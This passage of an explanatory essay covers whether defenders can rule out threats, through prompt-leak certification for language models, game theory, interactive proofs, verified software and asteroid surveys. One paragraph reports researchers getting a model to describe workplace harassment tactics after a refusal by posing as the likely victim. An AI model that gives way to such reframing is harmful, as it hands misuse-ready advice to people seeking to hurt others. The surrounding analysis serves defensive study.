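In Feng and Stiller's work on leaking prompts, a defender may modify a language model in any way that a string of limited length can describe, but the modified model must still give the required answers to a list of harmless prompts. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether some permitted modification stops every leak is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty comes from the number of modifications and the need to test each against every prompt. It doesn't depend on having to keep the model useful, because every modification in their proof preserves the harmless answers.

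If the defender instead chooses from a short, explicit list, the problem is only coNP-complete. With 20 candidates, for example, someone can prove that none of them works by giving one leaking prompt for each, and 20 prompts can be checked quickly. With the full range of modifications, the same kind of proof might need exponentially many prompts. Choosing from a short list may still be hard, but it is in the same complexity class as certifying a single system.

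A stronger defense avoids the search. If the defender can install a filter that runs Feng and Stiller's judge, the fast test for leaks, on each output and replaces every leak with a known safe answer, no prompt can cause a leak. The filter prevents harm without anyone having to prove that the model itself is safe. This works only if the judge can be trusted to recognize every harmful output and no output can bypass the filter.

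### When the order of moves stops mattering

So far the defender has had to choose one fixed defense, which the attacker can then study. Randomizing can remove the disadvantage of going first. Suppose a guard can protect either a museum or a bank. Attacking the museum when it is unguarded causes $6 million of damage, attacking the bank when it is unguarded causes $3 million, and attacking a guarded building fails. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses.

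| Damage in $ millions | Attack the museum | Attack the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the museum | 0 | 3 |
| Guard the bank | 6 | 0 |

If the guard has to announce a building first, the museum is the better choice, and the attacker does $3 million of damage at the bank. If the attacker has to announce first, the guard goes to the same building and prevents any damage.

Now let the guard choose the museum with probability *p*. Attacking the museum causes average damage of 6(1 − *p*) million dollars, and attacking the bank causes 3*p* million. Both equal $2 million when *p* = 2/3. With any other *p*, one of the attacks causes more. The guard can therefore limit the average damage to $2 million even after publishing these odds, as long as each day's choice stays secret.

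The attacker can do the same calculation. If he attacks the museum with probability *q*, he causes an average loss of 3(1 − *q*) million dollars when the guard is at the museum and 6*q* million when the guard is at the bank. These are equal when *q* = 1/3, and the average loss is again $2 million, so it no longer matters who announces their odds first. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928), the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many options.

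The odds also serve as short proofs, which make a universal claim as easy to prove here as an existential one. Checking two attacks is enough to confirm that no attacking plan can average more than $2 million against the guard's odds, because a mixture of attacks can't do better than the best attack in it. The attacker's odds similarly prove that no guarding plan can do better for the defender.

This does not contradict the results about Σ₂ᵖ. The short proof works because the whole table of outcomes can be written out. For a neural network, the table would need a row for every setting of the parameters and a column for every input. The theorem also guarantees only an average. The guard's best plan leaves the museum open to attack a third of the time, which would provide little security if an attack meant extinction.

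### Advice that both sides can read

In zero-sum games, learning how to defend also helps you learn how to attack. An attacker who hears that the guard protects the museum two-thirds of the time can work out that both attacks average $2 million, so his best plan may use both. He then finds *q*, the probability with which he should attack the museum, by solving 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q*. In larger games, this step requires solving a system of linear equations.

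Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that this method works in all generic games, meaning those without certain exact ties between payoffs. Almost all games are generic, because tiny random changes to the payoffs remove such ties. Finding an optimal strategy from scratch takes polynomial time, but the problem is P-hard, and researchers believe that splitting a P-hard problem among many processors can't speed it up very much. Systems of linear equations do split well, so knowing either the attacker's or the defender's optimal strategy turns a slow calculation into a fast one for the other side.

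The saving can be greater when a game has a short description but a huge table. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, L and R, and the attacker sends half of the total strength against one of them. The stronger side wins, a coin toss settles a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R. The best plans depend on whether the resources can be split into two groups of equal strength. If they can, as with strengths of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the attacker should choose L two-thirds of the time. If they can't, as with strengths of 1, 1 and 4, he should choose each target half the time. With many resources, deciding whether an equal split exists is NP-complete, but the answer can be read from the defender's optimal plan, which uses an equal split whenever there is one.

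Mattsson and colleagues investigated whether an AI can help people with good intentions without helping those with bad ones. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to expect, it described the tactics. Their theorem about public advice assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and every problem the defender can solve. It also assumes that both receive the same advice from the AI and that neither has a secret key needed to read it. Under these conditions, if the advice always enables the defender to compute an optimal strategy, it always enables the attacker to compute one too.

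The harm in this theorem is limited, though, because a guard who follows the optimal plan keeps the average damage to $2 million no matter what the attacker learns. The guard loses only the benefit of mistakes the attacker would otherwise have made. Defenders who ignore the advice may do worse, because they now face a better attacker.

Each assumption also suggests a way around the theorem. The AI's provider can vet its users, or the AI can encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. A defender with more computing power than the attacker may be able to use advice that the attacker cannot. Publishing selectively can also help. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations, two in which information helps only the defender and two in which it helps only the attacker. Publishing everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, the same as without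 advice, but publishing only the information that helps the defender raises it to 3/4.

### Convincing a skeptic by answering questions

An adviser might also be untrustworthy. Suppose a powerful AI claims that no attack on a system exists, and the defender lacks the computing power to check every case. Unless NP = coNP, some true claims of this kind have no short certificate, but the AI can still convince the defender by answering questions.

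In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that is limited to polynomial-time computation but can use random numbers. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim in the class. If the claim is false, any strategy the prover uses has only a small probability of convincing the verifier.

For a while it was doubtful that such proofs could cover all of coNP. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, lists a 1987 result that a fixed number of rounds is not enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In December 1989, researchers showed that interactive proofs can cover coNP if the number of rounds grows with the problem. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, has an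 interactive proof. Less than two weeks after their announcement, Adi Shamir extended the result to all of PSPACE. His paper *IP = PSPACE* (1992) also showed that interactive proofs cannot cover any problem outside PSPACE.

The method is called the sum-check protocol. Take a formula with three conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. not *x*
3. not *y*

The prover claims that no assignment satisfies all three. To turn this into arithmetic, write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, and multiplication combines the conditions:

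*g*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

This equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so the prover claims that the four values of *g* add up to 0. *g* also has a value when *x* and *y* are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier uses those values to test the prover.

1. The prover adds up *g* over both values of *y* and sends the result as a polynomial in *x*, which is *s*(*x*) = *x* − *x*². The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 0.
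2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 5. Since *s*(5) = −20, the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*, which is *t*(*y*) = −20 + 36*y* − 16*y*². The verifier checks that *t*(0) + *t*(1) = −20.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 3, and gets *t*(3) = −56. Putting 5 and 3 into the original formula gives (−7)(−4)(−2), which is also −56, so the verifier accepts.

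Now suppose that condition 2 is missing. Setting *x* to true and *y* to false satisfies the formula, so the correct sum is 1, but a dishonest prover claims that it is 0. The correct first polynomial is now *x*. It would fail the verifier's check, because 0 + 1 is not 0, so the prover has to send a different straight line. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the verifier's random *x* has at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing there. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false sum with a false quadratic in *y*, which agrees with the correct one for at most two values of *y*. The prover's total chance of deceiving the verifier is therefore at most 3 in 101. Choosing from a billion numbers would reduce that limit to about 3 in a billion.

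With two variables, it would be easier to try all four assignments, but with 300 variables there are 2^300 assignments and only 300 rounds, and the verifier's work in each round stays manageable. The two sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers from becoming enormous. The result is slightly weaker than a certificate, because the verifier has a tiny chance of error and someone who only reads the exchange afterwards has to trust that the verifier chose the numbers at random.

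The prover, by contrast, needs an enormous amount of computation. Computing the first polynomial for 300 variables directly means summing over 2^299 assignments, and nobody knows a general method that avoids exponential work. Even a superintelligence might be unable to compute it for formulas without helpful structure. Both sides must also agree on the formula before the protocol starts, so to prove that "nothing will wipe out humanity this century", somebody would first have to write a formula satisfied by exactly the threats that would work.

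## Threat spaces narrow enough to check

According to premise 4, the threat space that humanity faces is too large and unstructured for a defender to rule out everything in it. Size alone doesn't make a space unmanageable. There are infinitely many possible designs for a perpetual motion machine, but a physicist can reject all of them, including those nobody has drawn yet, without examining each one. Every such machine would have to put out more energy than it takes in, which would violate conservation of energy.

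### One proof for every case

An invariant can do the same for a computer program. It is a property that is true when the program starts and that no step can make false, so it is true in every state the program can reach.

Suppose a program stores incoming messages in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. A counter *n* starts at 0. When a message arrives, the program checks whether *n* is less than 8. If so, it writes the message to slot *n* and adds 1 to *n*. Otherwise it discards the message. Can any sequence of messages make the program write outside the eight slots?

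There are infinitely many sequences of messages, so nobody can test them all. But *n* is always a whole number from 0 to 8, because it starts at 0 and goes up by 1 only when it is below 8. The program writes only when *n* is below 8, so every write goes to one of the slots from 0 to 7. This argument doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so it also covers messages from future attackers.

Without the check, the ninth message would go to slot 8, which may hold another program's data or the address of the code to run next. Attackers have used such "buffer overflows" for decades to take over machines. Writing the check as "*n* is at most 8" would allow the same error, and the proof would fail at that step.

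Such checks reduce performance only slightly. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google added them to its existing programs in C++, an older language that does not require them. According to slides from LLVM (2025), a compiler project, the checks reduced performance by 0.3% on average, although the engineers had expected them to slow programs too much.

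### Treating some safe cases as unsafe

Many programs have no invariant this simple. A checker can then solve an easier problem that may lead it to reject a safe program but never to accept an unsafe one. Suppose a program takes a whole number *x* from 0 to 10, sets *y* = 10 − *x*, and writes to slot *x* + *y*, which is always slot 10. A checker that tracks only the range of each variable finds that *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 10, and calculates that the slot number lies between 0 and 20. It certifies the program if there are 21 slots, numbered from 0, but raises a false alarm if there are only 11.

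This method is called sound over-approximation. "Sound" means the checker never certifies an unsafe program, and "over-approximation" means it considers more possibilities than can really occur. The method is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that is right about every program, because this checker can reject some safe programs.

The method is less useful the more often it rejects systems that are in fact safe. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) calculated the longest their system could take to respond to an urgent signal from a device. The guaranteed limit was 481 microseconds, but the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. The guarantee is enough for a machine that can wait 500 microseconds, but not for one that needs a response within 200, even though the system may always respond that quickly.

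### Language models with one global step

Certifying that no prompt makes a language model leak a secret is coNP-complete in general, but Feng and Stiller found a restricted class of models for which it takes polynomial time. The models in this class use attention to combine information from different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head gives each token a weight and a value, and takes the weighted average of the values.

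Suppose a model has one head and leaks its secret exactly when this average is above 0.5. That happens exactly when the sum of

weight × (value − 0.5)

over all the tokens is above 0. Each token then has a score of its own, whatever the other tokens are, so the most dangerous prompt simply has the highest-scoring token in every position. If the prompt has two positions and their highest scores are 0.2 and −0.3, the total is −0.1 and no prompt leaks. With 300 positions and two possible tokens in each, the certifier needs 600 scores, although there are 2^300 prompts.

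The method still works if earlier layers make each token's weight and value depend on nearby tokens. The stretch of text that each token depends on can grow no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length, so the certifier can list every short stretch and track which ones fit together.

A second head in the final layer makes certification coNP-complete again. The model now adds two averages with different total weights, and how far a token moves each average depends on all the other tokens, so tokens no longer have separate scores. The hard cases are models that come very close to the cutoff. For any fixed number of heads, Feng and Stiller's algorithm can still quickly distinguish models that clearly cross the cutoff from models that clearly stay below it.

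With a second global layer, certification is coNP-complete even with one head in each layer and a comfortable margin around the cutoff, because the first layer lets a token's value depend on tokens anywhere in the prompt. Working language models have dozens of such layers with many heads in each, so they fall outside the tractable class.

### A verified kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a small kernel that a research group in Sydney designed so that they could prove things about it. They kept device drivers out of the kernel and wrote a prototype in Haskell, which both the programmers and the proof team could work with, before rewriting it by hand in C.

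In 2009 the group finished a proof that the C code does what a formal specification describes and nothing else. Klein and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled machine code and showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. A computer checked every step. The correctness proof assumes that a program running on seL4 may change any memory it has access to, in any way, at any time. This assumption allows for more than real programs do, so the proof covers malicious programs without describing any specific attack.

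Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the correctness proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools that other projects could reuse. In the larger of the proof's two stages, 80% of the work was establishing invariants. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years including its proof, or about $127 per line of code, compared with the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a lower grade of assurance.

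The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as the kernel, which supports the view that defense is harder. But the defenders do most of this work once, with some more whenever they change the code, while attackers could search the verified code forever and find no violation of the specification. According to seL4's own account of its proofs, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proof doesn't cover.

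seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these gaps. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, 1,200 lines of code that run at startup, and the hardware itself. The proof also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The other limit is size. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it. A phone's software has many millions of lines. At $127 per line, proving 5 million lines correct would cost $635 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because larger programs have more parts that affect one another.

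### Removing one class of flaws from Android

A less laborious method is to rule out one class of flaws across a large amount of code. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use, or use memory it has already released. Rust, a programming language, prevents them by inserting bounds checks and refusing to compile code that breaks certain rules about which parts of a program may use which memory. The compiler also rejects some harmless code, so programmers can mark a block as "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety. About 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, is in such blocks.

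Google has concentrated on writing new code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common.

Vander Stoep's comparison of the languages is more striking. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, whereas Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. An estimate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but even if the expected number were nearly five, the rate would still be about a thousand times lower than for C and C++. A more serious caveat is that testers and attackers have had less time to search the newer code.

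The one flaw was in an unsafe block of a program that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. It would have been hard to exploit because Android puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, and a program crashes if it writes into one of those zones.

Ruling out one class of flaws leaves the others. A memory-safe program can still send a password to the wrong server. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the patched flaws let attackers run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. Old code also remains in use. Google has added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem software, but that software includes tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++ code, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*.

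### Scarce ingredients

Some physical threats also share a requirement that defenders can check. Every nuclear weapon built so far needs fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hydrogen bombs need it too, because a fission bomb sets them off. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, compared with about 90% of typical weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium takes specialized plants, and so does making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel. A defender who controls the material doesn't need to know the bomb's design, just as checking the eight slots didn't require knowing the content of the message.

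The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors check a plant's accounts, in which the starting stock, plus what comes in and minus what goes out, should equal the final stock. A shortfall means theft, an unrecorded loss or a measurement error.

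If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Because of such errors, inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

The accounts also cover only the material and plants that inspectors know about. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The controls also don't remove existing warheads or stop "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Controlling fissile material makes new nuclear weapons much less likely, but it doesn't prove that nobody is building one.

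Synthetic DNA is a weaker bottleneck. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialized companies. Many companies compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but others don't screen, and some laboratories have machines that make DNA. Screening can also miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything in the database. In that respect, it is more like checking a list of known threats than checking for something every threat needs.

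An attacker may not need synthetic DNA, since many pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers. A bomb maker needs kilograms of fissile material, but a virus copies itself, so a missing sample too small to see can matter as much as a large one, and no accounting system can keep track of amounts that small.

### What the model and the specification omit

A proof covers a model of a device, and the real device may do things that the model leaves out. Suppose two programs run on seL4, and the kernel blocks all communication between them. They still share the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, and can use it to pass a secret one bit at a time. The first program fills the cache with its own data to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The second program then measures how long it takes to read its own data, which takes longer if the first program has pushed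 that data out of the cache.

Leaks of this kind are called hardware side channels. According to seL4's list of assumptions, its confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. The theorem is still true, but it describes a simpler machine than the hardware seL4 runs on.

Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work to close the gap. The kernel could give each program its own part of the cache. Where the hardware doesn't allow that, the kernel could clear the shared parts and wait a fixed time before the next program starts. In tests, some x86 and Arm processors, the kinds in most computers and phones, lacked the instructions to clear certain parts, so no kernel could close every timing channel on them. An experimental processor now has the missing features, and Sison's group is working on the proof. This is a good reply to the objection if chipmakers cooperate. But researchers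 had to discover the leak before they could add it to the model, and a proof about timing doesn't cover the electricity a chip uses, which can also reveal secrets.

The specification may also leave out a harm. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In the example with eight slots, the program discards the ninth message, and it still meets its specification if that message is a fire alarm. Even seL4 has a gap of this kind, because nobody has finished proving that its formal specification matches everything in the user manual. According to Sison, the unproven cases include calls in which one program has to wait for another.

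Finally, a proof about attackers depends on assumptions about what they can do. In *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015) propose verifying a defense once and using it to protect a whole class of programs, even ones with flaws. One such defense encodes a program's instructions with a secret key, so code that an attacker injects turns into nonsense when the computer decodes it. But other attackers string together instructions already in the program, so they don't need to inject any. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to prove that a defense will resist an attacker whose method is completely unknown.

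### Closed and open spaces

These objections have good replies when a threat space is closed, meaning that a known constraint applies to every threat in it, including those nobody has thought of. Large asteroids are a natural example, because they all follow the laws of motion. Engineers who discover a timing channel can add it to the model, and inspectors who discover a secret enrichment plant can change what they look for. The constraint still holds in both cases, because a new kind of message still has to get past the counter and a new bomb design still needs fissile material.

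The set of all future technologies is open in this sense, and nobody agrees on what it contains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is left inside. Premise 4 is much more plausible here because the methods that work for closed spaces are hard to apply.

The laws of physics constrain future inventions too, which rules out some threats, such as a weapon that creates energy from nothing. But known physics permits many of the catastrophes people worry about. A pandemic, for example, needs hardly any energy or material from the person who starts it.

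Another reply is to over-approximate by banning every new technology until somebody proves it safe. This can work on a computer, because a program can't reach the hardware without going through the kernel. Research has no such checkpoint, and an attacker working in secret wouldn't apply for permission. The ban would also block vaccines and other defensive inventions until somebody proved them safe, and the proof would need a specification of "safe" that covered every serious harm.

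A defender can block one class of threat at a time, but adversaries can move to another. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo searched a remote property in Australia for uranium. It never built a nuclear weapon, but in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent that requires no fissile material, and killed more than a dozen people.

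## Asteroid surveys as a way to rule out a natural threat

Astronomers have nearly ruled out one threat to humanity by searching for it. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most of these objects are small, but an asteroid about 10 km wide probably wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and even one 1 km wide would have global effects if it hit Earth. In the early 1990s, astronomers proposed finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km, a goal known as Spaceguard. They reached it around 2010, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023).

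### Why the search can succeed

There are only about 900 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km, and the population hardly changes within a human lifetime. New ones take millions of years to drift in from the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter, as Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues explain in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023). Large asteroids are also relatively easy to see. A 1 km wide asteroid reflects about 50 times as much sunlight as a 140 m wide asteroid of the same material.

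Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well, they can calculate where it will be for decades. The European Space Agency's software checks every known object for any chance of hitting the Earth within at least the next century, according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). Finding an asteroid once can therefore be enough to assess its possible impacts for about a hundred years. Small errors grow with time, and for asteroids that pass close to the Earth's orbit, Mainzer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at 80 to 100 years. Later generations will have to repeat the calculation, but they won't have to find the asteroid again. Unlike an attacker, an asteroid doesn't change course in response to what the defenders have checked.

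ESA reports that none of the 40,000 near-Earth asteroids known in November 2025 is a cause for concern in the foreseeable future. Almost 2,000 of them have some chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years, but most are very small, and the chance is typically far below 1%.

Cataloguing an asteroid is not always enough to rule it out as a threat, however. As of 2023, astronomers had observed almost half of the known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week. Grav and colleagues call these objects basically lost, because their orbits are too uncertain for anyone to know where to look.

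### Estimating how many are missing

Completeness is the share of a population of hazards that has been found. To calculate it, astronomers seem to need the size of the whole population, including asteroids nobody has seen. Biologists have the same problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what share of the next catch is marked. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

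Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered with a form of mark-recapture, in which the asteroids already in the catalogue count as marked. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes the method, which Harris had been using since 2001. A telescope scans the sky without regard to what is already known, and astronomers then check each detection against the catalogue. If the telescope detects 200 asteroids in some size class and 192 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 192/200, or 96%, complete for that class. If it lists 900 asteroids of that size, the total is about 900/0.96, or 938, so about 38 are missing from the catalogue.

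The number missing is much less certain than the total. It depends on only eight new asteroids, and chance alone could easily have made that five or twelve. A 95% confidence interval for the number missing runs from about 15 to about 75. (Software engineers use a similar method to estimate how many flaws they have not found.)

Besides chance, the method can err because it assumes that all asteroids of a given size are equally easy to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, of which 800 are easy to see and 200 are hard to see because of their orbits. Astronomers have found all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so the catalogue is 90% complete. A new scan detects 400 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, and 5 of those 10 are new. Since the catalogue already has 405 of the 410 detections, astronomers would estimate that it is almost 99% complete and is missing only 11 asteroids,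 when it is actually missing 100. The estimate is wrong because the new scan tends to miss the same asteroids that earlier searches missed.

Harris corrects for this with simulated surveys. He generates imaginary asteroids with realistic orbits and calculates which ones a telescope would detect. Since he knows how many asteroids he generated, he can work out the true completeness for each raw ratio. In the example, a raw ratio of 99% would correspond to a true completeness of only 90%.

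The correction depends on how accurate the simulated orbits are. Harris and Chodas (2021), in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, tested this with a newer model of the orbits, which made almost no difference to the result. They also analyzed four surveys separately and found no significant differences. These results support the correction, but all four surveys use ground-based telescopes that detect visible light, so they could miss the same asteroids. The infrared space telescope WISE provides a more independent check because it detects asteroids' heat instead of reflected sunlight. Its results also implied that astronomers had found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km by about 2011.

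### A rounding error

In 2015, Harris and the Italian astronomer Germano D'Abramo estimated there were 990 near-Earth asteroids larger than about 1 km. By 2017 astronomers had catalogued 884, so about 106 seemed to be undiscovered. Harris then noticed that a rounding error had inflated the estimate.

Astronomers usually sort asteroids by absolute magnitude, *H*, a measure of brightness that is lower for brighter objects. An *H* of 17.75 corresponds to a width of about 1 km for an asteroid of average reflectivity. The official catalogue rounded *H* to one decimal place, while Harris and D'Abramo counted asteroids in bins half a magnitude wide. An asteroid listed at 17.5 could be anywhere from 17.45 to 17.55, so a bin that was supposed to end at 17.5 ended at 17.55. Fainter asteroids are more numerous, and the extra 0.05 raised the estimated total by about 7%.

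The corrected total was 921 ± 20. The number of known asteroids was still 884, so only 37 were missing, and completeness rose from 89% to 96%. A 7% error in the total had almost tripled the estimated number missing. This can happen whenever a search is nearly finished, because the number missing is then a small difference between two large numbers. Harris and Chodas later avoided the binning error by ending their bins at values such as 17.75, halfway between the rounded values 17.7 and 17.8. Using discoveries up to August 2020, they estimated a total of 940 ± 10.

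Even a correct count depends on the brightness measurements. Grav and colleagues report that later recalculations lowered the estimated brightness of asteroids in this class by an average of 0.13 magnitudes, which moved about 100 of them below the 1 km line. Their 2023 catalogue lists 853 asteroids above the line, fewer than in 2017, even though astronomers had discovered more since then. The margin of ±10 did not account for this kind of change.

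### Measuring what a telescope overlooks

In *NEOMOD 2*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023) estimated the population in another way, using almost ten years of images from a telescope on Mount Lemmon in Arizona. For each set of images, they compared the known asteroids that should have been in view with the ones the software had detected. If the software detected 60 out of 100 known asteroids of a certain brightness, it presumably also missed about 40% of the unknown ones. They calculated these rates separately for each night and adjusted them for fast-moving asteroids, which leave faint streaks instead of dots.

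They then simulated asteroids and comets arriving from twelve regions of the solar system, applied the detection rates, and adjusted the model until the simulated discoveries matched the real ones. This gave an estimate of 936 ± 29 objects larger than about 1 km, very close to the estimate by Harris and Chodas. The two methods share some observations and a catalogue of magnitudes, so an error in that data could affect both estimates. Still, the agreement makes a serious mistake in either method less likely, at least for large asteroids. For objects down to about 9 m, of which telescopes see only a tiny fraction, Nesvorný and colleagues estimate about a third as many as Harris and Chodas.

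### Completeness by size

In November 2025 the catalogue had 877 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km and another 11,479 larger than 140 m, according to heise online's *Planetary Defense*. Dividing 877 by the estimated total of 936 ± 29 gives a completeness of 91% to 97%, although the magnitudes may have changed between the two counts. Completeness falls quickly for smaller asteroids.

| Size | Share found | Source |
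|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | about 96% | Harris's corrected estimate of 2017 |
| Over 140 m | 38% | Grav and colleagues |
| Over 140 m, judged by brightness | 47% | Nesvorný and colleagues |
| Over 140 m, judged by brightness | 55% | Harris and Chodas |
| 100 to 300 m | about 30% | ESA |
| 30 to 100 m | 2% to 3% | heise online |

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, put the three estimates for 140 m side by side and use their average. Most of the difference comes from how one decides that an asteroid is larger than 140 m. A telescope for visible light measures brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look exactly like a small pale one. The width in kilometers is

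*D* = (1329/√*p*) × 10^(−0.2*H*),

where *p* is the share of light that the surface reflects. With *p* = 0.14, the traditional assumption, an asteroid with *H* = 22 is about 140 m wide. With *p* = 0.03, which is typical of the dark ones, it is about 305 m wide, and a dark asteroid 140 m wide has an *H* of about 23.7. Counting only objects brighter than 22 therefore leaves out many dark asteroids that are large enough to matter, and these are also the ones that telescopes most often miss.

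The estimates of 47% and 55% use this limit of magnitude 22. Grav and colleagues modeled the actual sizes and use magnitude 23 when they need a brightness limit. Harris and Chodas estimate that there are roughly 39,500 objects brighter than 23, and the catalogue had about 13,400 of them, or 34%. Moving the limit by one magnitude thus lowers completeness from 55% to 34% without any disagreement about how many asteroids there are. The 47% and 55% estimates differ because they assume different totals, about 22,300 and 19,100 objects, given the 10,502 known in mid-2023.

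### New telescopes

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 m by 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Grav and colleagues calculated that existing surveys would need more than 30 years to reach 90% at their current rate, and that the rate would probably fall as the easier-to-find asteroids ran out.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should speed this up. It has an 8.4-meter mirror and photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. Its ten-year survey had begun by the end of June 2026, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues simulated the survey in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) and found that it would raise the number of known near-Earth objects to about 127,000. Astronomers expect it to raise the share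 of larger ones that have been found from 40% to 70%, according to Space.com's *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory found 11,000 new asteroids in a month and a half of early observations. Only 33 were near-Earth objects, and the largest of these was about 500 m wide (Williams, 2026, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory has Discovered 11,000 New Asteroids*). We would expect to see none above 1 km if astronomers have already found nearly all near-Earth objects of that size, though 33 objects are a small sample.

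NASA is also building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat. It was still in development in October 2026, when NASA (2026) announced that its sunshade was ready. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi*. Grav and colleagues predict that the catalogue will include about 76% of near-Earth asteroids above 140 m after the telescope's first five years, not counting Rubin's contribution. Mainzer and colleagues think NEO Surveyor has a reasonable chance of reaching 90% of the potentially hazardous ones after 10 to 12 years, in the late 2030s.

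### How a catalogue lowers the risk

Residual risk is the risk from hazards that nobody has found or stopped. If none of the known asteroids will hit the Earth, and the unknown ones are equally dangerous on average, a catalogue with completeness *C* leaves 1 − *C* of the original risk. Asteroids above 1 km once accounted for about 90% of the risk from impacts, according to Grav and colleagues. Finding 90% of them therefore removed about 81% of the total, and finding 96% removes about 86%. The reduction would be somewhat smaller if asteroids in hard-to-detect orbits also reach the Earth more often.

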